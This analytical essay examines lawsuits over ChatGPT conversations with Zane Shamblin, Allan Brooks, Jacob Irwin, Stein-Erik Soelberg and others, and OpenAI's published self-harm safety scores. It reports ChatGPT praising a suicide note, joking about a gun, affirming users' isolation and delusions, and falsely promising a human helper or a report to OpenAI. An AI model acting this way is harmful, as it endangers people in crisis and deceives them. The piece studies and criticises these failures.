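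The Raines also use the two scores to argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts before its launch in May 2024, and so concealed the danger. But OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of live models. The scores therefore probably describe GPT-4o as it was in summer 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn one update for excessive flattery, not the version it launched or the one Adam used in April. OpenAI also published the card 19 days before the suit, which weakens the claim of concealment, although few ChatGPT users read system cards.

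The scores do support the narrower criticism that GPT-4o's perfect result on the standard test was a poor guide to how it would handle long, difficult conversations about self-harm. In those conversations, it gave disallowed answers to about a quarter of the requests for instructions.

### Later scores on long conversations

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in these conversations. A chart caption adds that, when users ask for self-harm instructions, the October 3 version of GPT-5 is safer and "its safety holds up better over long conversations".

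That caption is closer to a measured length effect than anything in the August statement, because it concerns how safety changes over the course of conversations in one test. It also implies that safety held up less well in the comparison model. However, users' requests may have grown more dangerous toward the end of those conversations, which would lower the later scores even if length had no effect. OpenAI does not define "longer" in the text.

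The 95 percent figure should not be compared with scores from other tests. OpenAI reports that the new GPT-5 model scored 91 percent on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Because the two sets contain different material, the difference in scores does not show that ChatGPT is safer in long conversations. The Raines' comparison of 100 and 73.5 percent has the same problem.

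Even scores from a test with the same name can change between reports. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the October version of GPT-5 scored 93.3 percent on self-harm intent and the August version scored 87.4 percent. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum listed both versions at 89.3 percent. The version dates were the same in both reports, so the gap probably disappeared because the test conversations or the grading changed, or by chance. On self-harm instructions, the October version still scored higher, but both scores were about five points above those in the earlier report.

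OpenAI first reported a test better suited to long conversations in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March 2026. Its earlier tests graded one final reply to a fixed dialogue. In the newer test, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can drift as a real one might. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI repeated the test in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May and in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated models, in August.

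| Model, self-harm simulations | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.5% | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.0% | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | – | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | 90.1% |

The score for GPT-5.3 Instant fell by almost 11 points between the May and August cards. OpenAI warns against such comparisons because its policies, graders and test data change over time. Comparisons within one card are safer. In the August card, 3.3 percent of the June update's messages broke the rules, compared with 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI calls this decline in performance statistically significant. It released the model anyway and reported that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses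 about self-harm.

ChatGPT could therefore have given the same person better crisis responses in July 2026 than in May, and worse ones in August, simply because OpenAI had changed the model.

The simulations come closer to real use than the fixed dialogues, but the published scores average over whole conversations. Suppose a model sends 50 messages and five of them break the rules. It scores 90 percent whether those five are spread evenly or all come at the end, but only the second pattern suggests that its safeguards weakened. OpenAI could show which pattern occurred by reporting the score for each part of the conversation.

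The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's scores on mental health and self-harm measure only whether the model broke a policy, when it matters more whether the reply helps or harms the user. The "gentle suggestions" to seek help that the Raines describe from mid-March might well pass a policy test and still do little for someone who has just announced a suicide attempt.

OpenAI runs these tests on deliberately hard cases and without outer layers of protection such as classifiers, so the failure rates don't estimate what ordinary users encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further progress, with the new model improving on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of self-harm simulation.

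### Carrying warning signs forward

Some of OpenAI's newer work addresses a different difficulty with long conversations. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that a message may seem harmless on its own while a broader pattern, within one conversation or across several, suggests something more concerning. A model that answers such a message as it would have at the start may be making a mistake, because the earlier messages have changed what a good answer would be.

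Failing to connect an ambiguous question with a disclosure made 200 messages earlier is different from the decline OpenAI described in August 2025, when it wrote that safety training can weaken as messages accumulate. Making the same plain request for dangerous information early and late in a conversation would test for that decline, but it would reveal little about whether a model can make the connection.

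OpenAI announced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) to help ChatGPT recognize risk across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory feature. In over 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors.

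OpenAI reports that its May updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50 percent in long single conversations. In tests across several conversations, the improvement was 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50 percent is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share was at most about 67 percent before the updates, because a higher share would have risen above 100 percent. That would mean at least a third of responses in these deliberately difficult tests were not rated safe nine months after OpenAI first described the problem. Increases from 40 to 60 percent and from 60 to 90 percent would both fit the claim, but they would leave users with very different levels of protection.

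OpenAI also announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send chats showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying and follows safety rules more consistently in the company's tests. By late October 2025 it was redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, whichever model the user had chosen. This may well protect users, but it makes later chat logs harder to use as evidence. Replies before and after a user discloses distress may come from different models, so no one can attribute a change between them to the conversation's length unless the log records which model wrote each message.

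## Shamblin and the three other death suits of November 2025

Four of the seven lawsuits filed on November 6, 2025 concern people who died by suicide. *Shamblin v. OpenAI* is the most useful of the four for studying session length because Zane Shamblin's parents attached the log of his last conversation with ChatGPT, with every message timestamped to the second. The lawyers' public accounts of the other three deaths, those of Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti and Amaurie Lacey, contain much less about what ChatGPT wrote and when.

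### How Shamblin's use changed

Shamblin first used ChatGPT on October 3, 2023, for a computer science question. He died on July 25, 2025, at 23, two months after finishing a master's degree at Texas A&M University. The *Amended Complaint* (2026), which the Social Media Victims Law Center and its co-counsel wrote for his parents, divides the 22 months between those dates into a safe period and a dangerous one. In November 2023, ChatGPT answered a friendly greeting by explaining that it was a computer program without feelings. By late 2024, it was using slang, calling him by a nickname and drawing on details it had saved from earlier chats. The plaintiffs attribute this change to OpenAI's redesign of the product. But Shamblin wrote in the same slang, and chatbots tend to match a user's style, so some of the change may have come from his own messages.

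Shamblin first mentioned distress in late January 2024, when he wrote that he struggled with overthinking and had been putting off finding a therapist. ChatGPT encouraged him to see one and suggested how he might explain what he was looking for. That was a sound response to a mild disclosure, but it is a poor baseline for its 2025 responses because GPT-4o did not yet exist, OpenAI had not published the Model Spec, and he had not mentioned suicide.

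In August 2023, before his first chat, he told his parents that he had once considered suicide in high school. He became anxious and depressed toward the end of 2024, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants that December.

The complaint gives no reliable figure for how much Shamblin used ChatGPT. The lawyers write that he was using AI apps from "11 am to 3 am" every day, or 16 hours a day. In the log, Shamblin wrote that he had been on "one chat site" between those hours, and he later contrasted the role-play stories he wrote on "that chat site" with the ones he wrote in ChatGPT. The 16 hours therefore seem to have been spent on a different product, and the lawyers added "every day". He also mentioned that his ChatGPT history held thousands of messages, but didn't say over what period.

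On June 2, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had thought about a "way out" every day for about two months. The discussion lasted almost four hours, from 10:40 a.m. to 2:39 p.m. ChatGPT mentioned the suicide hotline twice, apparently once when he wondered whether he would finally buy a gun. In other replies it offered no resources and told him it noticed him and wasn't going anywhere.

Over the following weeks ChatGPT repeatedly approved of his silence toward his family. When he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, it told him he didn't owe anyone his presence. After police checked on him at his parents' request, it described letting his father's call ring as a "power move". On June 26 he wrote that cutting himself off was making his decisions lock into place. ChatGPT's reply, as quoted, echoed his sense of inevitability and included no crisis resource.

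ChatGPT's replies on July 4 were inconsistent. It offered to help Shamblin write a short message to his siblings, but it also called his isolation a "lifeboat". When he wrote more, it told him that it was letting a trained human take over. He asked whether it could do that, and it replied that it could not.

There is some sign of a decline here, since ChatGPT mentioned the hotline on June 2 but not in the quoted reply of June 26. However, a single reply selected by the plaintiffs' lawyers is weak evidence, and ChatGPT did recognise the danger on July 4, although it then made a false promise. OpenAI's two disputed rule changes, which complicate the Raine case, both came before June 2, so they cannot explain a difference between June and July, though an update to the model could.

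These weeks also show that a single session can be hard to define. Shamblin started a thread on May 31 that lasted until July 4, and much of this material probably comes from it. Measured by time, that is a 34-day session, though he spent most of it doing other things. The number of messages would be more informative, but the complaint doesn't give it.

### The last night

Shamblin opened a new conversation from his parked car at 11:36 p.m. on July 24 and sent his last message at 4:11 a.m., about four and a half hours later. CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of his messages, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025). According to CNN's report, which the television station KTVZ also carried, ChatGPT first mentioned a hotline number about four and a half hours into the conversation.

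The complaint supports that timing. The lawyers count one mention of the hotline in the whole conversation, among the replies ChatGPT gave between 3:54 and 4:11 a.m., which was 4 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 34 minutes after the opening message.

The first five rows below come from the log, and the last comes from the complaint's narrative.

| Time | Since first message | What Shamblin disclosed | ChatGPT's response |
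|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 p.m. | 3 min | He was drinking and about to "jump in" to the abyss | Offered to keep him company |
| 12:04 a.m. | 28 min | He had written a goodbye note | Praised the note |
| 12:11 a.m. | 35 min | These might be his final words | Told him it would not try to change his mind |
| 12:29–12:32 a.m. | 52–56 min | He had a gun and would say when he was about to use it | Joked and continued the conversation |
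| 1:23 a.m. | 1 h 47 min | Roughly when he planned to die | Suggested light topics |
| 3:54–4:11 a.m. | 4 h 17 min–4 h 34 min | Repeated farewells | Mostly promised a human helper, once with a hotline number; otherwise affirmed his decision |

The lawyers' summary is less precise about this sequence than their own exhibit. They write that Shamblin told ChatGPT about the gun, the note and his plan, and that ChatGPT responded by offering to "post up right here for a bit". In the log, ChatGPT made that offer in reply to the 11:40 message, 49 minutes before he first mentioned a gun. Its actual replies to the gun and the plan were also bad, but a reader who relied on the summary would think that he had disclosed everything at the start.

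The legal claims at the end of the complaint also refer to "actual suicide attempts" and detailed technical instructions, although the narrative describes neither. This wording may come from another complaint. The log is much better evidence than the prose around it. Its header dates the last update to September 2025, weeks after Shamblin died, perhaps only because his mother recovered the account.

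### Whether the safeguards weakened during the night

ChatGPT's crisis response was inadequate almost from the beginning of this conversation. In his fifth message, Shamblin made an ambiguous remark about jumping in. He was answering ChatGPT's question about whether he was still staring into the abyss, but ChatGPT did not ask what he meant. He then clearly referred to a goodbye note in four almost identical messages between 12:03 and 12:08 a.m., which look like successive edits of one message. The first refers to "my note", the second to "my goodbye note", and the fourth adds a list of things to do before he died. ChatGPT praised all four. By 1:23 a.m. he had sent 39 messages, and ChatGPT had not mentioned a hotline.

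Hours of earlier messages cannot explain failures in the first half hour of a conversation. ChatGPT gave no crisis resources in response to the goodbye note, but it eventually gave a hotline number in response to the farewells at 4 a.m. If OpenAI's safeguards normally start strong and weaken over a session, ChatGPT should have handled the note much better than the farewells.

A new conversation on this account still drew on earlier ones. ChatGPT answered Shamblin's first greeting in the slang that the two had used for months. When he asked whether it remembered their recent chats, it listed several of them, then recalled how he had felt in an earlier conversation about the abyss. The plaintiffs claim that the memory feature made ChatGPT seem to understand him better than any human could. Through that feature, months of earlier use could influence even the first reply of the night. ChatGPT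 began to fail early in this session, but after months of use.

On June 2, when Shamblin wondered about buying a gun, ChatGPT gave him the hotline. On July 25, when he had one with him and wrote that he intended to use it, ChatGPT joked about it. The second response was worse, although the disclosure was more dangerous. It also came less than an hour into a new conversation, while the first probably came on the third day of a long thread, so the two replies fit an effect of span better than an effect of session length. This is a rough comparison based on one pair of replies. Shamblin was joking on the second occasion, which may have hidden the danger, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the seven weeks between.

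ChatGPT's replies also appear to have gotten worse during the night. At 11:48 p.m. Shamblin mentioned that an aunt had driven to his apartment after he stopped answering messages. ChatGPT called the visit "love in motion" and told him that he was still somebody's person. Some time after 1:23 a.m., he wrote that he would miss his younger brother's graduation if he died. ChatGPT replied that missing it was not a failure, "just timing". At around 2 a.m. he asked why he was stalling, and ChatGPT told him that he wasn't. By then it was arguing against his own reasons to wait, which is worse than failing to offer help.

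Even so, the decline was uneven. At 12:11 a.m. ChatGPT told him that it would not try to drag him back "into the light", but an hour later it suggested that a peaceful night still lay ahead of him. Its dismissal of the graduation also resembles its advice about his mother's birthday in early June, so it may have been repeating an earlier pattern in its responses about his family. Shamblin's messages also changed as he became more intoxicated and more definite about his plans.

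The last 17 minutes come closest to a controlled comparison, because the model, the wording and the amount of earlier interaction barely changed. According to the lawyers, Shamblin sent the same short farewell at least eight times. ChatGPT affirmed his decision in its first two replies, promised a human helper in the next five, one of which included the hotline number, and affirmed his decision again in the last. The second and third replies alone would suggest that the safeguard had started working, and the seventh and eighth alone that it had stopped. When responses vary this much within minutes, a few excerpts from different months can't establish a trend.

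It is unclear what produced the promises of a human helper. On July 4 ChatGPT told Shamblin that such a message "pops up automatically", but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own workings. The July 4 message addressed him by name and was mostly in ChatGPT's usual lower case, which suggests that the model composed it. If so, the model's training led it to recognise a crisis and then invent a remedy. By July 25 the promise had probably lost any value for Shamblin, because ChatGPT had already admitted that it was false. A safeguard can become less effective when the user stops believing it, even if the model produces it as reliably as before.

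Replaying the message about the goodbye note could separate several of these explanations. A tester could send it many times to the same version of GPT-4o under three conditions:

- from a new account with no history
- in a new conversation that carries Shamblin's saved memories
- at its original place in the log

Similar failure rates in all three would mean that the safeguard was weak from the start. A higher rate with the saved memories would suggest that the span of use weakened it, and a further rise at the original place in the log would suggest that the session itself did too. Repeating the test with the same message placed after 3 a.m. would show whether several more hours made a difference.

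### Enneking, Ceccanti and Lacey

The table below draws on the Shamblin complaint and, for the three other deaths, on the case summaries and petition for coordination written by the plaintiffs' lawyers. "Missing" means that these sources give no information, not that the number was zero or the event did not happen. The full complaints may fill some of the gaps.

| | Shamblin | Enneking | Ceccanti | Lacey |
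|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 23 | 26 or 32 | 48 | 17 |
| Span of use | 22 months | "months-long" | probably over two years | missing |
| Hours or messages a day on ChatGPT | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| First disclosure and response | Overthinking, January 2024: encouraged therapy. Suicidal thoughts, June 2025: two hotline mentions in four hours | missing | missing | missing |
| Last response | Affirmed his decision | missing | missing | missing |
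| What ChatGPT refused | no refusal quoted | missing | missing | missing |

Joshua Enneking died in August 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother's lawyers allege that ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him information about a method. They also allege that it had told him police would intervene if he disclosed an imminent plan, that he spent hours describing such a plan in detail on the day he died, and that no one came.

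That makes Enneking's the only other case of the four with a known long final exchange, although "hours" could mean two or ten. As in Shamblin, ChatGPT allegedly promised human help that did not exist. The length of the conversation may not have caused this failure. A tester could ask ChatGPT in a first message what happens when someone discloses an imminent plan, and check whether the answer is true. The lawyers' summary does not date the promise, so it could have come early or late in his months of use.

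Joe Ceccanti's case involves a different kind of crisis, a break with reality. He was among ChatGPT's earliest users and at first had no problems with it, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. After GPT-4o arrived, he came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics, and his exchanges with ChatGPT became a mix of symbols, gibberish and poetry. His wife, Kate Fox, urged him to stop using it. When he tried, the lawyers write, he had withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown in which he didn't recognise her or himself. He was in psychiatric care twice before his death, the second time for only a few hours.

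If this account is right, Ceccanti used ChatGPT for well over a year without harm, and trouble began after OpenAI changed the model. That is evidence that a long span of use isn't dangerous by itself. GPT-4o in particular could still have become less safe the longer he used it, especially if memory let his beliefs build up from one conversation to the next. Telling whether the model was unsafe from the start or became so with use would require knowing how soon after the change his delusions began and whether he was using ChatGPT more heavily by then. The lawyers' summary omits both facts, as well as how ChatGPT responded when he showed signs of delusion and whether he was still using it when he died.

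The lawyers' petition in the file of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives Amaurie Lacey's age (17), his father's legal claims and a standard sentence about the harm. It includes nothing about his conversations, so we know from it that he died after using ChatGPT, but not how long those conversations were.

Only the Shamblin plaintiffs describe a change in how ChatGPT responded to distress, from encouraging therapy in January 2024 to affirming his decision on the last night. Fox's lawyers describe a change in her husband and in the content of his conversations, but mention no crisis response. The account of Enneking's case mostly covers his final day, and the account of Lacey's gives only the outcome. Both the Shamblin and Fox plaintiffs blame the changes mainly on OpenAI's redesign of ChatGPT, rather than on the accumulation of messages.

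The February 2026 order joined these suits to the coordinated group without resolving any dispute about what happened in them. It barred the parties from filing motions over evidence during the pause, but required them to keep negotiating in good faith over requests they had already made.

Shamblin's parents are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Their suit is civil, so it cannot end in a criminal conviction, but a breach of criminal law can help to prove negligence.

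In the petition, the lawyers predict that OpenAI will use the same defences in all of the first eight ChatGPT cases. The defences it has raised against the Raines would not all work equally well in Shamblin's case. OpenAI could point out that he had suicidal thoughts in high school, years before he used ChatGPT. It would find it harder to argue that he got around the safeguards with a fictional pretext, because he described the note, the gun and the plan as his own, although he and ChatGPT spent much of the hour after midnight discussing a character based on him.

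## Brooks and Soelberg: a full transcript and a disputed one

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, survived his crisis and gave journalists a full transcript of his ChatGPT conversations from that time. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the first lawsuit over their deaths relies on the part of his conversations that appeared on social media. The plaintiffs in both cases allege that ChatGPT strengthened a user's delusions over weeks or months.

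A chatbot's crisis responses are harder to grade for delusions than for suicidal thoughts. A reader can count how often the chatbot gave a hotline number, but has to judge when an odd idea about mathematics or surveillance has become a belief the chatbot should question.

### Brooks's three weeks in May 2025

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and occasional complaints about life. His lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), say the trouble began in May 2025, when he asked for a simple explanation of pi and got an ordinary, correct answer. He then remarked that current mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT named the theory, told him it could break the encryption that protects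 global payments, and helped him write warnings to security agencies in the United States and Canada.

The lawyers write that Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Elsewhere they give "over ten hours per day" and a period of four weeks, which fits the same total, since 300 hours over 28 days is 10.7 hours a day.

According to the complaint, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. These checks come unusually close to the repeated measurement needed to test whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, because one person put a similar question to one product dozens of times within a month. If the lawyers are right, ChatGPT failed the first check as well as the later ones, so its failure rate could not have risen over time. The checks would then be evidence that a safeguard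 was missing from the start.

The complaint reproduces two of these replies with their dates. On May 13, shortly before 3 a.m., ChatGPT answered Brooks's question about whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop by telling him that it was not role-playing and he was not hallucinating. On May 19, he wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania". ChatGPT listed several warning signs, including that he had barely been sleeping, and then told him he was neither manic nor delusional. The second reply is arguably worse, because ChatGPT contradicted a relative who had voiced concern. But the replies differ in more than their dates, because Brooks was also reporting something more serious on May 19.

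ChatGPT's claims became more extreme. It began by praising a remark about mathematics and later told Brooks that a national security agency was probably watching him in real time. A count of failed responses would not show this change, since each reply would count as one failure. Someone with the transcript could instead grade the replies by severity and check whether they got worse when Brooks's own messages had not become more extreme.

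### A second opinion from Gemini

Brooks stopped believing in the discoveries after he described them and their risks to Google's chatbot, Gemini. It put the chances that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The better answer may have come from starting a fresh conversation, but Gemini was also a different model, and Brooks may have described the theory more sceptically by then.

A tester could distinguish between these explanations with a replay like the one that would help in Shamblin's case. The tester would ask both models the same final question twice, once after the full conversation and once after a neutral summary in a new chat. If GPT-4o rejected the theory only in the new chat, the earlier messages would be the cause. Gemini's answer after the full conversation would show whether a model that had given sound advice at the start could also be led to accept the theory.

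When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the theory and then, after a long exchange, admitted that it had reinforced a false narrative. Its best answer about the theory therefore came near the end of the conversation, but it may have been agreeing with Brooks, who had changed his mind, rather than responding to a safeguard. In a reply on May 24, ChatGPT told him that none of it had been real, "Not even a little", in the same dramatic style it had used to praise him. He later told Michigan Public (2026) that he was having suicidal thoughts after he learned the truth. In the May 24 reply, as reproduced by the lawyers, ChatGPT consoles him at length but doesn't suggest a doctor or a help line.

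ChatGPT also claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT could not do this. Two months later, ChatGPT made a similar false promise when it offered Zane Shamblin a human helper. Both users were in distress and had asked for, or seemed to need, human help.

The case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder, also does not fit a simple pattern of safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on, because the safeguard seems to have worked only late in the exchange. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts Rolling Stone's report that Taylor told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to "spill blood". ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him, but it later tried to calm him and urge him to seek help.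 Police shot him dead that day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

### What the analyses of the transcript measured

The New York Times published its analysis of Brooks's conversations in August 2025. According to Futurism, the underlying document is 3,000 pages long. Adler then studied the chats with Brooks's permission and published his own analysis in October. Nolan describes both analyses but mentions no comparison of ChatGPT's failure rates early and late in the three weeks.

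Adler applied classifiers designed to detect behaviour likely to reinforce delusions. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had developed them in research with MIT and made them public. Brooks's lawyers reprint Adler's chart, which shows that the classifiers marked 83.2 percent of ChatGPT's messages as over-validating, 85.9 percent as showing unwavering agreement and 90.9 percent as affirming that the user was unique.

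These percentages come from a single conversation, titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", with just over 200 messages from ChatGPT. Landymore presents them as shares of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks in general, but Adler warns in the caption that the rate varies between conversations. The sample may be a small part of the full transcript. The three full replies in the complaint are roughly 200 to 350 words each, and 200 replies of 300 words would total 60,000 words, about 6 percent of a million-word transcript.

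An average this high limits how steep any trend could have been. If we treat the conversation as exactly 200 messages, the software marked about 166 of them, or 83.2 percent. The largest possible rise between the two halves would be from about 66 marked messages in the first 100 to all of the second 100. The marked messages could also have been spread evenly or concentrated in the first half.

Brooks's theory probably predates this conversation. ChatGPT coined the term "chronoarithmics" while the two were developing the theory, so unless Brooks renamed the chat later, the theory already existed when he opened it. A high rate in the chat's first messages could therefore reflect what ChatGPT remembered from earlier chats. Running the same classifiers over all of Brooks's conversations in order, including his ordinary ones from 2023 and 2024, would show when the rate rose and whether it dropped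 each time he opened a new chat. A drop each time would point to session length, while a rate that stayed high would fit memory, a change in the model or a change in Brooks.

The classifiers also do not measure failure, since a reply that reassures a distressed man that he is not weak may count as validating and still be appropriate. GPT-4o was flattering many people that spring, which led OpenAI to withdraw one update. Without the rate for ordinary conversations in the same month, it is hard to say how much of the 83.2 percent was specific to Brooks's long exchange.

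Adler thinks OpenAI had software that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His results, like the moderation scores in the Raine case, support only the claim that the software could detect the problem. Adler also recommends that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. This would help if the text of the current conversation causes the model's errors, but less if memory carries the delusion into the next chat.

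An OpenAI support agent eventually wrote to Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". The company later told Fortune that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions. In these statements, neither the agent nor the company attributed what happened to the length of his conversations.

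### Irwin and Madden

In the same month, Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, came to believe that he had discovered faster-than-light travel. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), his lawyers give an unusually detailed record of his chatbot use. The last two figures below are each averaged over 48 hours, in which he sent 467 and 1,460 messages respectively.

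| Period | Messages Irwin sent per day |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | 10–20 |
| From April 2025 | about 50 |
| May 18–19 | 234 |
| May 21–22 | 730 |

Brooks's lawyers write in his complaint against OpenAI that the duration of uninterrupted use "appears to be correlated" with the risk of delusions. Irwin's dates show why such a correlation is hard to interpret. By May 18 he had already told his mother about the discovery and had not slept for days. His heaviest use came three days later, so it cannot have started the belief, though it may have deepened it. People in a manic state often talk and write far more than usual, so some of the surge was probably a symptom. He entered a psychiatric hospital on May 26 and had spent 63 days in inpatient care by the end of August. A psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

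The record contains no early period in which ChatGPT handled Irwin's theories well. The lawyers write that it responded almost exclusively with agreement and praise from the time he began submitting them. His earlier messages were about work, so they did not test the same safeguard.

The complaint shows how a long span of use could influence new conversations. One of ChatGPT's saved memories about Irwin described his breakup, weight loss and depression, then recorded "multiple major breakthroughs, culminating in the invention of ChronoDrive", his name for the imaginary faster-than-light system. The memory stored a delusion as a biographical fact. A new chat that drew on it would have begun with that false premise, even if Irwin's first message was harmless. Replaying the chat with and without the memory would show how much this mattered.

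Brooks and Irwin had both used ChatGPT since 2023 without trouble, and both developed grand theories about time in the spring of 2025. Their lawyers used much of the same wording in both complaints. In Brooks's, they even allege a "fatal injury" in California, although he is alive and lives in Canada. But shared drafting cannot explain similar quotations from two people's logs. A change to GPT-4o could explain both the timing and the resemblance more simply than safeguards wearing down separately in each case at the same time. The lawyers were also looking for people harmed by that model in that period, so such coincidences are more likely among their clients.

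Hannah Madden is the third living plaintiff from November 2025. Her lawyers' public summary, Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, alleges that ChatGPT convinced her during 2025 that her friends were not real and that she was not human, pushed her to quit her job and run up debts, and advised her to turn away police who came to her home. The summary gives no message count and no early response to compare with the later ones.

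### One killing, two lawsuits

Soelberg, a former technology worker, had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol before he turned to ChatGPT. He and Adams shared a home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) dates their deaths to August 3, 2025, while Daily Journal gives August 5. Police found the bodies two days after the killing, which probably explains the difference.

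First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court. Its lawyers write that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built it into a universe that became his entire life. When a blinking printer in his mother's office disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly called it a surveillance device and said she knew about it. When he claimed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, it allegedly treated this as part of an assassination plot.

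Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's own estate, sued in federal court on December 29, 2025. Her lawyers allege that he spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months. In a press release, her law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), says that ChatGPT at first confirmed suspicions Soelberg already had and "before long" was suggesting new delusions.

The two accounts overlap but differ on what ChatGPT contributed. In the bank's account, as Courthouse News reports it, Soelberg introduced the delusions and ChatGPT developed them. In Lyons's, ChatGPT also began to introduce delusions itself. Each account suits the estate it supports. Adams never asked ChatGPT for anything, so her estate has to connect ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg with a danger to someone else, and its lawyers write that ChatGPT "put a target" on her back. Soelberg's estate has to present a man who killed his mother as a victim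 of the same product.

Lyons's version is more useful here because it alleges that ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time. Testing it would require the date of each new delusion and a record of who mentioned it first. Even if ChatGPT introduced a growing share of the delusions, it may have been just as ready to invent things on the first day. Once a user and a chatbot have invented a conspiracy with many members, almost any detailed continuation adds another member, so the shared story could explain the increase.

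OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case covered the same events. It also accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A duty to warn may also depend on which of those risks OpenAI knew about.

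Because of the order, two sets of lawyers with different reasons for choosing excerpts can now seek the same log in two courts.

### Who holds a log and who chooses from it

The bank's lawyers say they don't have that log. They allege that OpenAI is withholding the complete chat history and has cited a separate confidentiality agreement to justify this, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*. The article also cites Ars Technica's reporting that OpenAI has no clear policy on a user's data after death. The Saudi newspaper Okaz writes that OpenAI declined to respond to the accusations or to explain why it had not shared the logs. On the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI called the events heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

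OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to withhold the messages. The conversations are intimate, and the estate asking for them represents the person Soelberg killed, so its interests may conflict with those of his own estate. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the missing messages would embarrass the company. But it leaves the bank's lawyers relying on conversations posted to social media, presumably by Soelberg himself. Someone convinced that enemies surround him is likely to post the replies that agree with him and leave out any that told him to see a doctor. The lawyers write that ChatGPT never gave him a common-sense or benign answer, but they can't know that without the full history.

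Such a selection could make ChatGPT's replies seem to get worse even if they didn't. Suppose that Soelberg mentioned a delusion 100 times in the spring and 100 times in the summer, and that ChatGPT responded badly, by supporting the delusion, 40 times in each period. Suppose also that in the spring he posted one reply in ten regardless of what it said, which gives 4 bad replies and 6 good ones, but that in the summer he posted one in ten of only the supportive replies, which gives 4 bad replies and no good ones. The share of bad replies in his posts would rise from 40 to 100 percent, although ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

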